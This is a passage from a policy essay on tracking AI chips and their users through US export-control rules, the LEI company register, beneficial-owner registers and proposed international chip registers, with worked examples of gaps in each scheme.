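Egan and Heim recognized this limit. They cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide each had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, but nobody knew exactly how many contained AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted Washington to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks and eventually to create an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

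The November 2026 rule uses that leverage over chips, and it covers almost the opposite of what the 2024 draft would have covered. It applies to businesses like Megaspeed's in Malaysia but not to ByteDance's rentals from data centers in the United States. The 2024 draft would have covered those rentals, at least if ByteDance had made them in its own name.

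## Licenses that count chips by country and list their users

The 2024 draft would have left most customer records with the cloud companies. Under licensing, the government gets the records instead, because an exporter has to describe a sale to BIS before shipping. If every large sale of AI chips needed a license, BIS would gradually build a record of who owned the chips and where they were. The Biden administration tried to set up a system like this in its final days.

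### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips worldwide, with some exceptions. BIS argued that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks, but that they would also bring large benefits when used by vetted organizations.

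Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse a license for countries in the bottom tier, which were Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a cap.

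BIS (2025) set the cap at 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, this is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

A government could get its country's cap doubled by giving Washington certain assurances. Newer chips would have used up the cap quickly. Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 racks came to about 1.08 billion TPP, more than Malaysia's entire basic cap.

BIS planned to add up the TPP on the licenses it granted for each country and to post online whether the country had reached its cap. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. This total would have been simple to keep, but it would have measured what exporters were allowed to ship rather than which chips were in use. It would also have left out chips delivered before 2025, small orders and deliveries to approved data center operators.

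*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, questions whether BIS could have kept even this total up to date. Companies would have had reason to apply early, based on provisional orders, to claim part of the cap before competitors did. BIS meant to limit each license to the quantity on a purchase order, but the order could be conditional on getting the license.

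The record would have had a large gap for the top tier. Buyers based there could have received chips without a license by signing a certificate about how they would use them. BIS would have received the certificate only if a buyer's total reached 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

### What approved operators had to report

A company that wanted to run large data centers in a middle-tier country could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it receive chips without individual licenses. Companies from top-tier countries could get a single approval for many countries (universal status), while others needed a separate approval for each country (national status).

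Approved operators had to report twice a year the type and number of chips in each of their facilities, along with any chips they had moved, lost, sold or scrapped. These reports were in effect a chip register, though only for approved companies. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the country, and BIS gave reply times from nearby servers as an example.

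National operators had to list their current customers in these reports, but universal operators did not. A Malaysian cloud company would have had to name its customers in Malaysia, while an American cloud company operating nearby would not. BIS limited what both kinds of operator could do for customers. For example, they needed its permission to train the most advanced models for companies based outside the top tier.

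The regulation requires only "a list of current customers." An operator could have complied by giving their names, without disclosing who owned each customer, how much compute it rented, or for how long. Megaspeed would probably have needed national status to install 249 racks. Its list should then have included Apex, but not necessarily Alibaba.

### A small order from two sellers

BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a buyer outside the bottom tier receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without a license. The limit applied to the buyer's purchases from all sellers combined.

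Suppose a Thai company buys 1,000 H100s from one seller in March and orders 1,000 more from another in June. Each order comes to

1,000 × 15,800 = 15,800,000 TPP,

which is well within the limit. Together they come to 31,600,000, which is over it by 4,700,000, or about 300 chips.

Before shipping, the June seller must get a signed certificate from the buyer, but the buyer certifies only that it has not already received 26,900,000 TPP that year. By June the Thai company has received 15,800,000, so it can sign truthfully, and the seller then ships about 300 chips too many. To avoid this, the seller would have to ask for the exact total, which the form does not request, and trust the buyer's answer.

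BIS would have known more than either seller. Sellers had to email BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s, so it would have had notice of both orders and could have added them up. However, the exception did not require BIS to reply, and it gave sellers no way to look up a buyer's total. BIS had planned a public web page for countries' caps but nothing similar for companies.

A buyer could also have kept BIS in the dark by placing smaller orders. Nine orders of 200 H100s, each from a different seller, come to 3,160,000 TPP apiece, just below the level for advance notice. The total is

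9 × 3,160,000 = 28,440,000 TPP,

again over the limit. BIS would have learned of these sales from copies of the certificates, which sellers could send up to 30 days after shipping. The standard wording described the goods in general terms and had no space for the number of chips.

The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. CSIS points out that a buyer could still have drawn on another company's unused allowance. The exception did not permit transfers within the country, but a seller would probably not have noticed one.

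This is the clearest case so far of a rule that firms could not follow using only their own information. Even two careful sellers and an honest buyer could have broken the limit by accident. The only missing fact was the buyer's running total, which BIS could have tracked and let sellers check without a worldwide registry.

### Why the rule failed

Opposition started before the rule came out. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that many American technology companies had warned that the rule would disrupt their business. Allied governments and AI industry leaders argued that it could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it complained that giving dozens of countries "second-tier status" damaged relations with them, according to Kharon, a company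 that researches sanctions risks.

The case for the rule was that narrower controls were easy to evade. CSIS had doubts about enforcement but concluded that the rule and a companion rule on chip manufacturing closed most of the earlier loopholes. Under worldwide licensing, a company like Megaspeed would have had to deal with BIS before buying large numbers of chips.

Most of these objections were to the caps and the ranking of countries, not to the reports that operators had to file, so the rule's failure is weak evidence that governments would reject a registry. It does suggest that they will resist one if the United States uses it to decide how many chips they can have.

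### The January 2026 list of remote users

The next attempt to record users was in a rule on chip exports to China itself. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licenses to export advanced AI chips there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that score below 21,000 TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed.

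The change covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese firm may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

An exporter seeking this review must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list does not have to include customers from other countries, such as Singapore and Germany, or even Syria and Iraq, which are under US arms embargoes.

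The exporter usually won't know these names, so it has to get them from the data center or from someone else involved in the sale. It must also send BIS a description of how the data center screens its customers to keep out military users, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List.

One license condition gives the data center a reason to list all its users. Unless BIS agrees, the data center must not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the license. An unlisted customer could rent the chips but, without that agreement, could not lawfully take its model elsewhere. This penalizes an AI developer, but not a customer that only wants to run an existing model.

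BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what exporters certify, by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not commit BIS to contacting the listed users or visiting the data center. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test the speed of a sample of the chips before each shipment, but exporters don't need outside proof of the users' identities.

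Applicants must submit the list of "intended" users with their application. The rule sets no date for updating the list and does not expressly require an update when customers change, although the limit on transferring weights may prompt some operators to report new customers. A data center can keep its chips for years, so the list could soon be out of date.

Applications come in through one online system, so BIS can compare the user lists, though the rule does not commit it to doing so. Exporters cannot see one another's lists. Neither the rule nor the 2024 draft requires registration numbers, which would help match names. The rule also does not require applicants to state how much compute each user will get, so BIS could not work out a customer's total from the lists even if it matched every name.

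BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, few enough that one analyst could probably compare them in a spreadsheet. It estimated that they would require 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That seems far too little time to collect the names of a data center's customers, let alone its resellers' customers.

The rule's cap on sales raises a similar problem, because the total may include sales by several companies. An exporter has to show that the total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If several companies sell the same chip, each would need the others' figures to be sure. The manufacturer may have them, and BIS can combine what applicants submit, but a reseller has no obvious way to get them.

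Critics mostly objected to the sales rather than to the list. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) quotes Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that BIS would struggle to verify how the chips were used once they reached China, and that the exports could greatly increase China's supply of compute. It also quotes Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS, who thought the administration had conceded too much. The paper describes the opposing argument that a complete cutoff would speed up China's development of its own chips, while limited sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

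### The worldwide draft of March 2026

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), this was the same rulemaking as the AI Diffusion Rule under a new title. A week later, Bloomberg reported that BIS was considering a license system based on how much compute a company wanted to buy.

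The Fudan scholars, drawing on the press reports, describe three tiers:

| Size of purchase | Approximate TPP | Reported treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips | Below 60 million | Limited exemption, probably with conditions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | 60 million to 12 billion | US approval before applying for a license |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Above 12 billion | Security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI |

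The TPP figures use the earlier value of 60,000 per chip. On that basis, the top tier began at about 15 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for an entire country, and the exemption was more than twice the old annual allowance for small orders.

The middle tier would have come closest to recording users. According to the Fudan scholars, applicants would probably have had to disclose a data center's purpose, its business model and the companies leasing its compute. These details are somewhat uncertain because BIS never published the draft, and the scholars filled some gaps by reasoning from existing rules and from bills such as the Chip Security Act.

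They mainly object that disclosure would be one-sided. To get chips, a cloud company would probably have to name its customers, and it could lose their trust by doing so. American officials might also claim the right to inspect servers and read operating logs in other countries, which the scholars see as a threat to those countries' sovereignty and data security. They argue that the investment condition would draw foreign capital into the American industry and leave other countries to use compute on American terms.

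Chinese scholars have an interest in discouraging other countries from joining American controls. But Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, shared part of their concern. Although he thought the draft could help stop chips from reaching the wrong users, he worried that the administration would use worldwide licensing as leverage over allies rather than for security. The objection about disclosure applies to almost any registry that one government runs alone, even if it sets no caps and asks for no investment.

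A White House official soon told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views on export controls, and another called it a very early set of ideas. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The White House's regulatory website did not include an explanation. Three days later, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of a program to promote exports of American AI systems.

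BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* now lists organizations that can receive AI chips in the United Arab Emirates without a license. They include the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 and eight American firms. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

This list is public, so a seller can confirm that a buyer is approved without relying on the buyer's word. It doesn't include quantities or name the approved companies' cloud customers. Companies exempt from licensing also don't file the applications that would have recorded their purchases, so BIS lacks those figures unless it collects them another way.

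### The fields each scheme would fill

| Field | AI Diffusion Rule | January 2026 China rule | March 2026 draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Yes, with gaps for small orders and top-tier buyers | Yes | Probably, for larger purchases |
| Number and location of chips | Yes, for approved operators; planned deliveries for license holders | Planned deliveries | Probably planned deliveries |
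| Companies renting the chips | National operators' customers only | Intended users connected to eight places | Probably, for larger purchases |
| Renter's ultimate parent | Not requested | Needed to decide who belongs on the list, but not a separate entry | Unknown |
| Compute per renter | Not requested | Not requested | Unknown |
| Start and end of each rental | Not requested | Not requested | Unknown |
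| Regular updates | Twice a year for approved operators | None specified | Unknown |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have produced the best record of chips, and the January 2026 rule produces the most specific list of users. Together they would still omit how much each customer rents and for how long. Cloud companies already record both in their billing systems, so these would probably be the easiest fields to add.

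Ownership would be harder to check. The January rule depends on who the renter's ultimate parent is, but the exporter gets that information from a data center, which may have got it from the renter. BIS can compare the names on two applications, but it needs a source outside the sale to find out whether two differently named companies belong to the same group.

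## Company identity numbers and ownership registers

Financial regulators discovered in 2008 how hard it is to tell which companies belong to the same group, so they built a worldwide register of companies. Each company has a code called a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and anyone can look up the record behind a code for free. The register is the closest working model for the part of a compute registry that would identify customers, though it contains nothing about computers.

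### Why finance needed a common code

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, other firms could not work out how exposed they were to it and its subsidiaries (Money and Banking, *Managing Risk and Complexity*, 2017). No standard system identified all the companies in the group.

Inconsistent names were part of the trouble. The Financial Stability Board's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), the plan for the new system, points out that records might call one bank "Morgan", "JPM" or "J.P. Morgan", and a computer could take these for three firms. (The Board is an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators.)

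An American company could already have one identification number from the Federal Reserve, another from a securities regulator and several more from tax offices and commercial data vendors, according to *Collective Action* (Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed, 2017). The vendors made money by selling access to their codes, so they limited how customers could use them. In 2001 the International Organization for Standardization received a request to look into a common business identifier, but the request sat idle for years.

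The Financial Stability Board blamed two problems. Every firm wanted its own system to become the standard, and a code was of little use to the first companies that got one because few others had one. Similarly, a compute provider that alone demanded registration numbers would annoy its customers and have no other provider's records to compare with its own.

The G20 governments asked the Board for a plan in 2011 and endorsed it in June 2012, but the details were harder to agree on. Couillault and colleagues, the first leaders of the system's oversight committee, describe a meeting in Mexico City in June 2013 that had stalled when the chair called a coffee break. After private talks, American and European authorities agreed to accept codes from the same group of issuers.

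### What a record contains

An LEI is a code of 20 letters and digits. The Board's report gives YUV8PRHOZSRFRC4JO269 as a sample. The characters do not describe the company, so the code can stay the same when the company changes its name or moves. No company may have more than one, and a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity needs its own.

The first part of the record identifies the company. It gives the company's official name, the address where it is legally formed, the address of its headquarters, any entry in a local business register, and the dates when the record was created, was last updated and is due to expire. Listing the two addresses separately is useful for export controls because the license test for AI chips depends on where the headquarters is. The Alibaba group's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

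The second part covers who owns the company. Since May 2017 the system has asked companies to name their direct parent and their ultimate parent.

### Regulators, a foundation and local issuers

Regulators set policy through the Regulatory Oversight Committee, which any public authority can join if it accepts the committee's charter. The founders chose a charter that does not bind governments because they thought a treaty would take too long to negotiate and be hard to change. Four regions have equal numbers of seats on the executive committee. Otherwise the United States, with seven regulators on the full committee, could have outweighed countries that sent one.

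The committee can't sign contracts or employ staff, so a nonprofit, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), runs the system. It sets technical standards, publishes the data and contracts with the issuers. Its founders wanted a host country that would not have too much influence, so they set it up under Swiss law, which also makes a foundation's purpose difficult to change.

GLEIF may ignore the committee's advice, but it must disclose publicly that it has done so. The Financial Stability Board can replace GLEIF's directors. As a last resort, the committee can withdraw its recognition of GLEIF, a step that Couillault and colleagues say insiders called the "nuclear option". GLEIF would then have to hand its infrastructure to a successor.

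Companies deal only with the issuers, which include Bloomberg, stock exchanges and the French statistics agency. An issuer checks a company's details and assigns the code. It is then supposed to recheck the record every year. Several issuers often compete for customers in the same country.

The Board planned for fees to cover costs without producing a profit. Each company pays a fee set by its issuer, typically tens of dollars a year, plus a contribution to the central bodies. Because companies pay, anyone can look up the data for free. However, a company that no longer needs its code has little reason to keep paying.

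### How much of the world the register covers

The system had about 3.1 million active codes at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), and issuers had added about 92,000 in the previous three months. The active count includes companies that have stopped renewing their codes. Only 62% of records were in good standing, and nearly 1.2 million were out of date.

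| Country | Codes | Renewal rate, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 369,000 | 78.5% |
| Germany | 236,000 | 74.4% |
| China | 101,000 | 2.2% |
| Japan | 13,000 | 89.8% |
| Thailand | 2,000 | 34.4% |
| Seychelles | 2,000 | 31.3% |

The United States has about 335,000 LEI codes. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells them, calculated from GLEIF's April 2026 data that 60% of American codes had lapsed, compared with 55% in Britain and 15% in India.

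A lapsed code still identifies the right company, but the company may have moved or changed hands since anyone last checked. Coverage is worst in the countries where export officials would most want it. China has many codes but almost no renewals. Thailand and Brazil, two of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, have only about 6,000 codes between them.

Issuers could fully confirm the name and address in 87.9% of records from official sources. The ownership data is much thinner. About 4% of companies name an ultimate parent that has its own code, and another 4% name one that doesn't. About 88% report that they have no ultimate parent under the system's definition, and the remaining 4% do not make the information public. Where the parent has a code, issuers have fully confirmed 52.3% of the links, so

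4% × 52.3% ≈ 2%

of records lead to a confirmed and coded ultimate parent. Many of the 88% are probably correct, because small independent firms and investment funds often have no parent. But a chip seller can't tell which of them have an owner that the definition leaves out.

### When the accounts do not show who is in control

The ultimate parent in an LEI record is the highest company that includes the entity in its consolidated financial statements, according to the exchange operator Euronext. Consolidated statements present a group of companies as if it were a single business.

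GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* gives the committee's reasons for defining parent companies by accounting rules: the definition works for both banks and manufacturers, the rules have become more similar across countries, and outside auditors check the results. The committee accepted that the rules serve a different purpose, informing investors. McKenna, GLEIF's head of standards, described accounting parents as a first step that left many other forms of ownership and control for later. In their *User Survey on Level 2 Data*, ROC and GLEIF ask how the data could serve users better, but still define parents by accounting.

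A company's accounting parent can differ from whoever actually controls it. Individuals don't publish consolidated accounts, so a company owned entirely by one person has no parent in the register. If two companies each own half of a third, neither may consolidate it. Conversely, many Chinese internet groups consolidate companies in which they hold no shares, because contracts give them control.

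A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) record could have identified Swiftdata as Megaspeed's registered owner, but it had no field for naming Alice Huang, whom Singapore's police called a key controller.

Companies can also decline to name a parent for approved reasons. The committee has since consolidated them to make the data easier to use, according to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*.

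### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS made ownership data far more important to exporters. Until then, putting a company on the Entity List did not restrict its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too, so a blacklisted company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS noticed and published another rule.

Under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), the restrictions automatically cover any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The Treasury Department has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions. BIS also applied its version to a list of military end users and to some sanctioned parties, but not to subsidiaries in the United States.

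BIS works through an example with four companies. Companies A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C, and B owns 15%, so

35% + 15% = 50%,

and the rule covers C. Company C owns 50% of Company D. The rule now treats C as if it were on the list, so it covers D too. Multiplying the stakes would give a different answer, because A and B together have an economic interest of only

50% × 50% = 25%

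in D. The rule doesn't multiply. It asks at each step whether restricted companies own at least half of the next one.

The exporter must then apply the strictest license terms that apply to any restricted owner. In the example, exporters need a license to sell A anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it, while sales to B need a license only for items on the control list, and BIS decides case by case. Sales to C and D therefore follow A's terms, and would even if A held the 15% stake and B the 35% stake.

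If A sold one percentage point of C to an unlisted buyer, the total would fall to 49% and the rule would cover neither C nor D. BIS would still treat the large minority stake as a red flag that calls for more checks.

A server maker with an order from D might look it up in the LEI register. At best, D's record names C as its parent. The register probably names no owner above C, because a company with 35% of the shares usually does not consolidate the business, and one with 15% almost never does. C would then truthfully report that it has no parent. The server maker could check every name it found against the Entity List, find no match and still need a license for the sale.

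The server maker would also be liable. BIS can penalize violations of the rule under strict liability, so it doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew about A and B. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), an exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't establish the size of that owner's stake must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception.

BIS acknowledged that the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. It suggested that exporters use commercial vendors, some of which already trace ownership for Treasury sanctions. But Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) says no commercial tool can add up stakes held by companies on different lists. Both claims could be true, since adding up owners across several lists is harder than tracing one owner's subsidiaries.

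One of BIS's stated aims was to reduce its own work. Before the rule, its staff researched a subsidiary once and published the name for everyone. Under the rule, every exporter that dealt with the subsidiary would have to do the research or buy it. The claim that enforcement falls on firms without the means to do it is stronger here than in most chip cases, because BIS required exporters to find facts that often are not public and did not give them a complete list of the subsidiaries covered.

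### Suspended until January 2027

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled it to return automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications over the year. That figure doesn't include the ownership checks that exporters would have to run on a much larger number of customers before concluding that no application was needed.

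BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold past its scheduled return, until January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. China announced a matching step on November 9, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It would suspend for two more months its ban on sending the 16 entities goods with both civilian and military uses.

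Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will come back in January. Exporters therefore have to decide whether to pay for ownership research that a trade deal could make unnecessary.

BIS is again listing companies one at a time. When it blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, it had to name five related companies individually. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for ordinary goods, because the ultimate parent test already covers chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. But the suspension leaves a gap for subsidiaries whose blacklisted parent is based outside China, such as in Singapore.

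### Laws that get in the way of asking

The European and Chinese laws that Parker Poe sees as obstacles to collecting ownership data work in different ways.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so a chain consisting only of companies, like the one from A to D, mostly falls outside it. The conflict begins when a shareholder is a person. A firm may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but that obligation has to come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American export rule does not count. The firm would usually have to argue that it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the shareholder's privacy. This makes it harder to check who owns a customer and creates legal costs, but it probably isn't a general ban on such checks.

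China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is a more direct threat. Since 2021 it has barred organizations from carrying out or assisting foreign measures that China considers discriminatory against its citizens and companies, and those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. A supplier that asks a Chinese customer about its shareholders and then refuses the order because of an American blacklist could be accused of breaking this law. It is less clear that the question alone would support such an accusation. A lawsuit in China would be a serious risk for a large server maker with factories there, but not much of one for a data center operator with no business in the country.

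In 2012, while planning the LEI system, the Financial Stability Board noted that some countries restricted the sharing of ownership data, and it suggested keeping sensitive records in their home countries with strict limits on access. GLEIF, which now runs the system, instead records only relationships that companies can lawfully make public. Companies file their own details, so a supplier can look up a customer without having to question it. A compute registry could avoid some legal disputes in the same way, but it would have the same gaps wherever companies were free to withhold ownership information.

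### Registers of the people behind companies

Governments have tried to fill part of this gap with registers of beneficial owners, which are mainly meant to stop money laundering. Such a register could have listed someone like Alice Huang if the company had reported her honestly.

The United States passed a law creating a register of company owners in 2021, and companies began reporting to FinCEN, part of the Treasury, in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they no longer had to include American owners.

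That exemption covers companies like ALX Solutions, Hao Global and Janford Realtor, which appeared in the American smuggling cases. The original register would not have warned their suppliers, because it was never open to the public, and a smuggler could have filed a false name. But investigators would have had a sworn statement of ownership to start from, and if it was false, they could have prosecuted whoever filed it.

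American banks still have to identify the owners of their company customers. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed a permanent exemption from collecting this information again each time an existing customer opens another account, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The exemption is already in effect, and the law firm welcomes making it permanent because it sees little value in repeating the same questions. Chip sellers can't access the banks' files either.

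EU countries had to let any member of the public see their ownership registers until November 2022, when the EU's highest court struck down the requirement. The court found that public access interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, and other countries followed.

A 2024 EU directive restored access to ownership registers for people with a "legitimate interest" and gave member states until July 10, 2026, to put this into law. Journalists and civil society groups qualify by default when their work concerns money laundering. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify if they want to avoid any connection to money laundering. A Taiwanese server maker checking a European buyer for export control purposes would have to qualify under a category like this, and it might have to apply separately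 in each country where part of the ownership chain was registered.

Beneficial owner registers identify a person, whereas the chip rules concern where a parent company is headquartered. An operator would therefore also need an LEI record or something similar.

### How the financial register spread

Companies joined the LEI system because regulators made the code a condition of doing business, not because they saw its benefits. The first rules covered derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. American and European authorities required the code in reports of these trades, and by early 2017 issuers had assigned almost 500,000 codes. From January 3, 2018, companies in the EU needed a code to continue trading securities, according to LEI Ireland's *Legal Entity Identifier Statistics for the Republic of Ireland*. Brokers had to turn away clients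 that didn't have one.

India applied the same idea to loans. *LEI in figures* reports that after April 30, 2024, companies owing banks 100 million rupees or more needed a code to renew or extend their credit. The number of Indian codes grew by 49.2% in 2025, while the worldwide total grew by 13.5% (Kech, 2026).

This also helps explain who renews. LEI Worldwide attributes India's low lapse rate to the code's link with live banking obligations. A company that wants to keep borrowing has to keep its record current. A company that needs a code only once, or trades rarely, can let it lapse without much consequence. In 2017, Couillault and colleagues were already worried that renewals were lower than expected and that some planned requirements had never been introduced. About 26% of codes had lapsed when the trade publication A-Team Insight reported on the register, which was then less than half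 its present size. The share is now 38%.

A broker applying the European rule only has to check whether the client has a code, and a client that fails to register bears the consequences. The Affiliates Rule instead makes the seller responsible for what the customer hasn't disclosed, even though the customer has no duty to disclose anything.

Export officials could copy the financial rule by forbidding suppliers to sell or rent large amounts of compute to any customer without a current code. Providers' records would then share an identifier. But requiring codes would not by itself reveal customers' parent companies. Every company that got or renewed a code in the second quarter of 2026 filled in the parent section, and a company can fill it in by declining to answer. For compute, officials would have to treat withholding a parent's name as a reason to refuse the sale.

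## Proposals for an international chip register and the chemical weapons precedent

The LEI system can identify a company, but its records contain nothing about chips. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international registers that would track them. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald suggested one to help enforce export controls, in which chip owners would report possession, transfers and scrapping, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Most of the other proposals aim instead to stop anyone from training a dangerously powerful AI model. For that purpose, the most important facts are where the chips are and what they are doing, while export officials also need to know who is using them.

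### Four proposals compared

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way for governments to verify that companies and other governments are obeying rules on training large models. The method depends on a directory of who owns each AI chip. Another proposal would have an international nonprofit keep a register of chips, their owners and the customers who rent them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining records of chips from the factory onward with identity checks on cloud customers, so that the most dangerous training could be halted.

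The most complete proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They regard AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs until that danger has passed.

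| Proposal | What the record contains | Who reports | Who checks | Who may look | What follows a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip's identifier and owner | Chip factories, then each holder | Inspectors for a group of governments | Governments checking compliance; wider access left open | The last holder is responsible; large losses lead to an investigation |
| Nonprofit register | Chips, owners, sales, rentals and destroyed chips | Manufacturers, buyers, sellers and cloud companies | The nonprofit and national regulators | Everyone, by default | Fines, lost deposits or loss of access to chips |
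| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production, holders and declared use; cloud use under verified names | Chipmakers, chip holders and cloud companies | Regulators, international inspectors and certified auditors | Mainly policymakers and regulators | Fines, sanctions or loss of chips and cloud access |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips in clusters larger than 16 H100s | Governments | International inspectors, alongside national intelligence agencies | A central technical body, which shares information with members | Surprise inspections, then sanctions and possibly stronger measures |

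### Counting chips at the factory

Counting could start at the factory because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the main bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a chip register as feasible in the near term and compares it to how inspectors account for nuclear material.

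In Shavit's scheme, the count has four steps:

1. Monitors count the silicon wafers leaving each factory, for example by filming key machines continuously.
2. The wafers go to other plants, which cut them into chips and package them. If any go missing on the way, the most recent holder is responsible.
3. When a finished chip reaches its owner, the directory links the chip's identifier to that owner.
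4. The owner reports any later sale or damage.

The register's total would come from the factory count, which buyers could not change. Most of the records in the smuggling cases, by contrast, began as statements by the buyer. A smuggler could still register under a false name, but the chips would stay listed under that name until someone else accepted them.

The nonprofit proposal would strengthen the last step by requiring the buyer to confirm each transfer. Otherwise, a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it had kept or sent elsewhere. Under this rule, the Thai company that Hsu named to Lenovo would have had to confirm receiving the chips. Hsu could have arranged for an accomplice to confirm, but an inspector could then have asked to see the chips in the accomplice's possession.

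Inspectors would not need to see every chip. Suppose 1% of the chips registered to an owner have disappeared. Each chip that an inspector picks at random then has a 99% chance of being there, and the chance that 230 such chips are all there is

0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The inspector therefore has about a 90% chance of discovering that something is wrong. The sample is about the same size whether the owner has 20,000 chips or 2 million.

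Catching a forbidden training run takes many more checks. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, which inspectors would compare with the owner's training records. The estimate of how many chips they would need to check assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations. About 1,300 of those chips could finish the run in 30 days. To have a 90% chance of finding one of them within a month, inspectors would have to examine roughly 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

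Ten million such chips would be as fast as 30 million H100s, compared with the roughly 22 million the world had at the end of 2025. The number of inspectors would have to grow with the number of chips, so 232 may soon be too few. The scheme also needs secure chip software and a reliable way to detect faked training records, which Shavit treats as an unsolved problem.

### How the proposals deal with renting

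Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how much compute is in use, but only two would make compute providers identify their customers.

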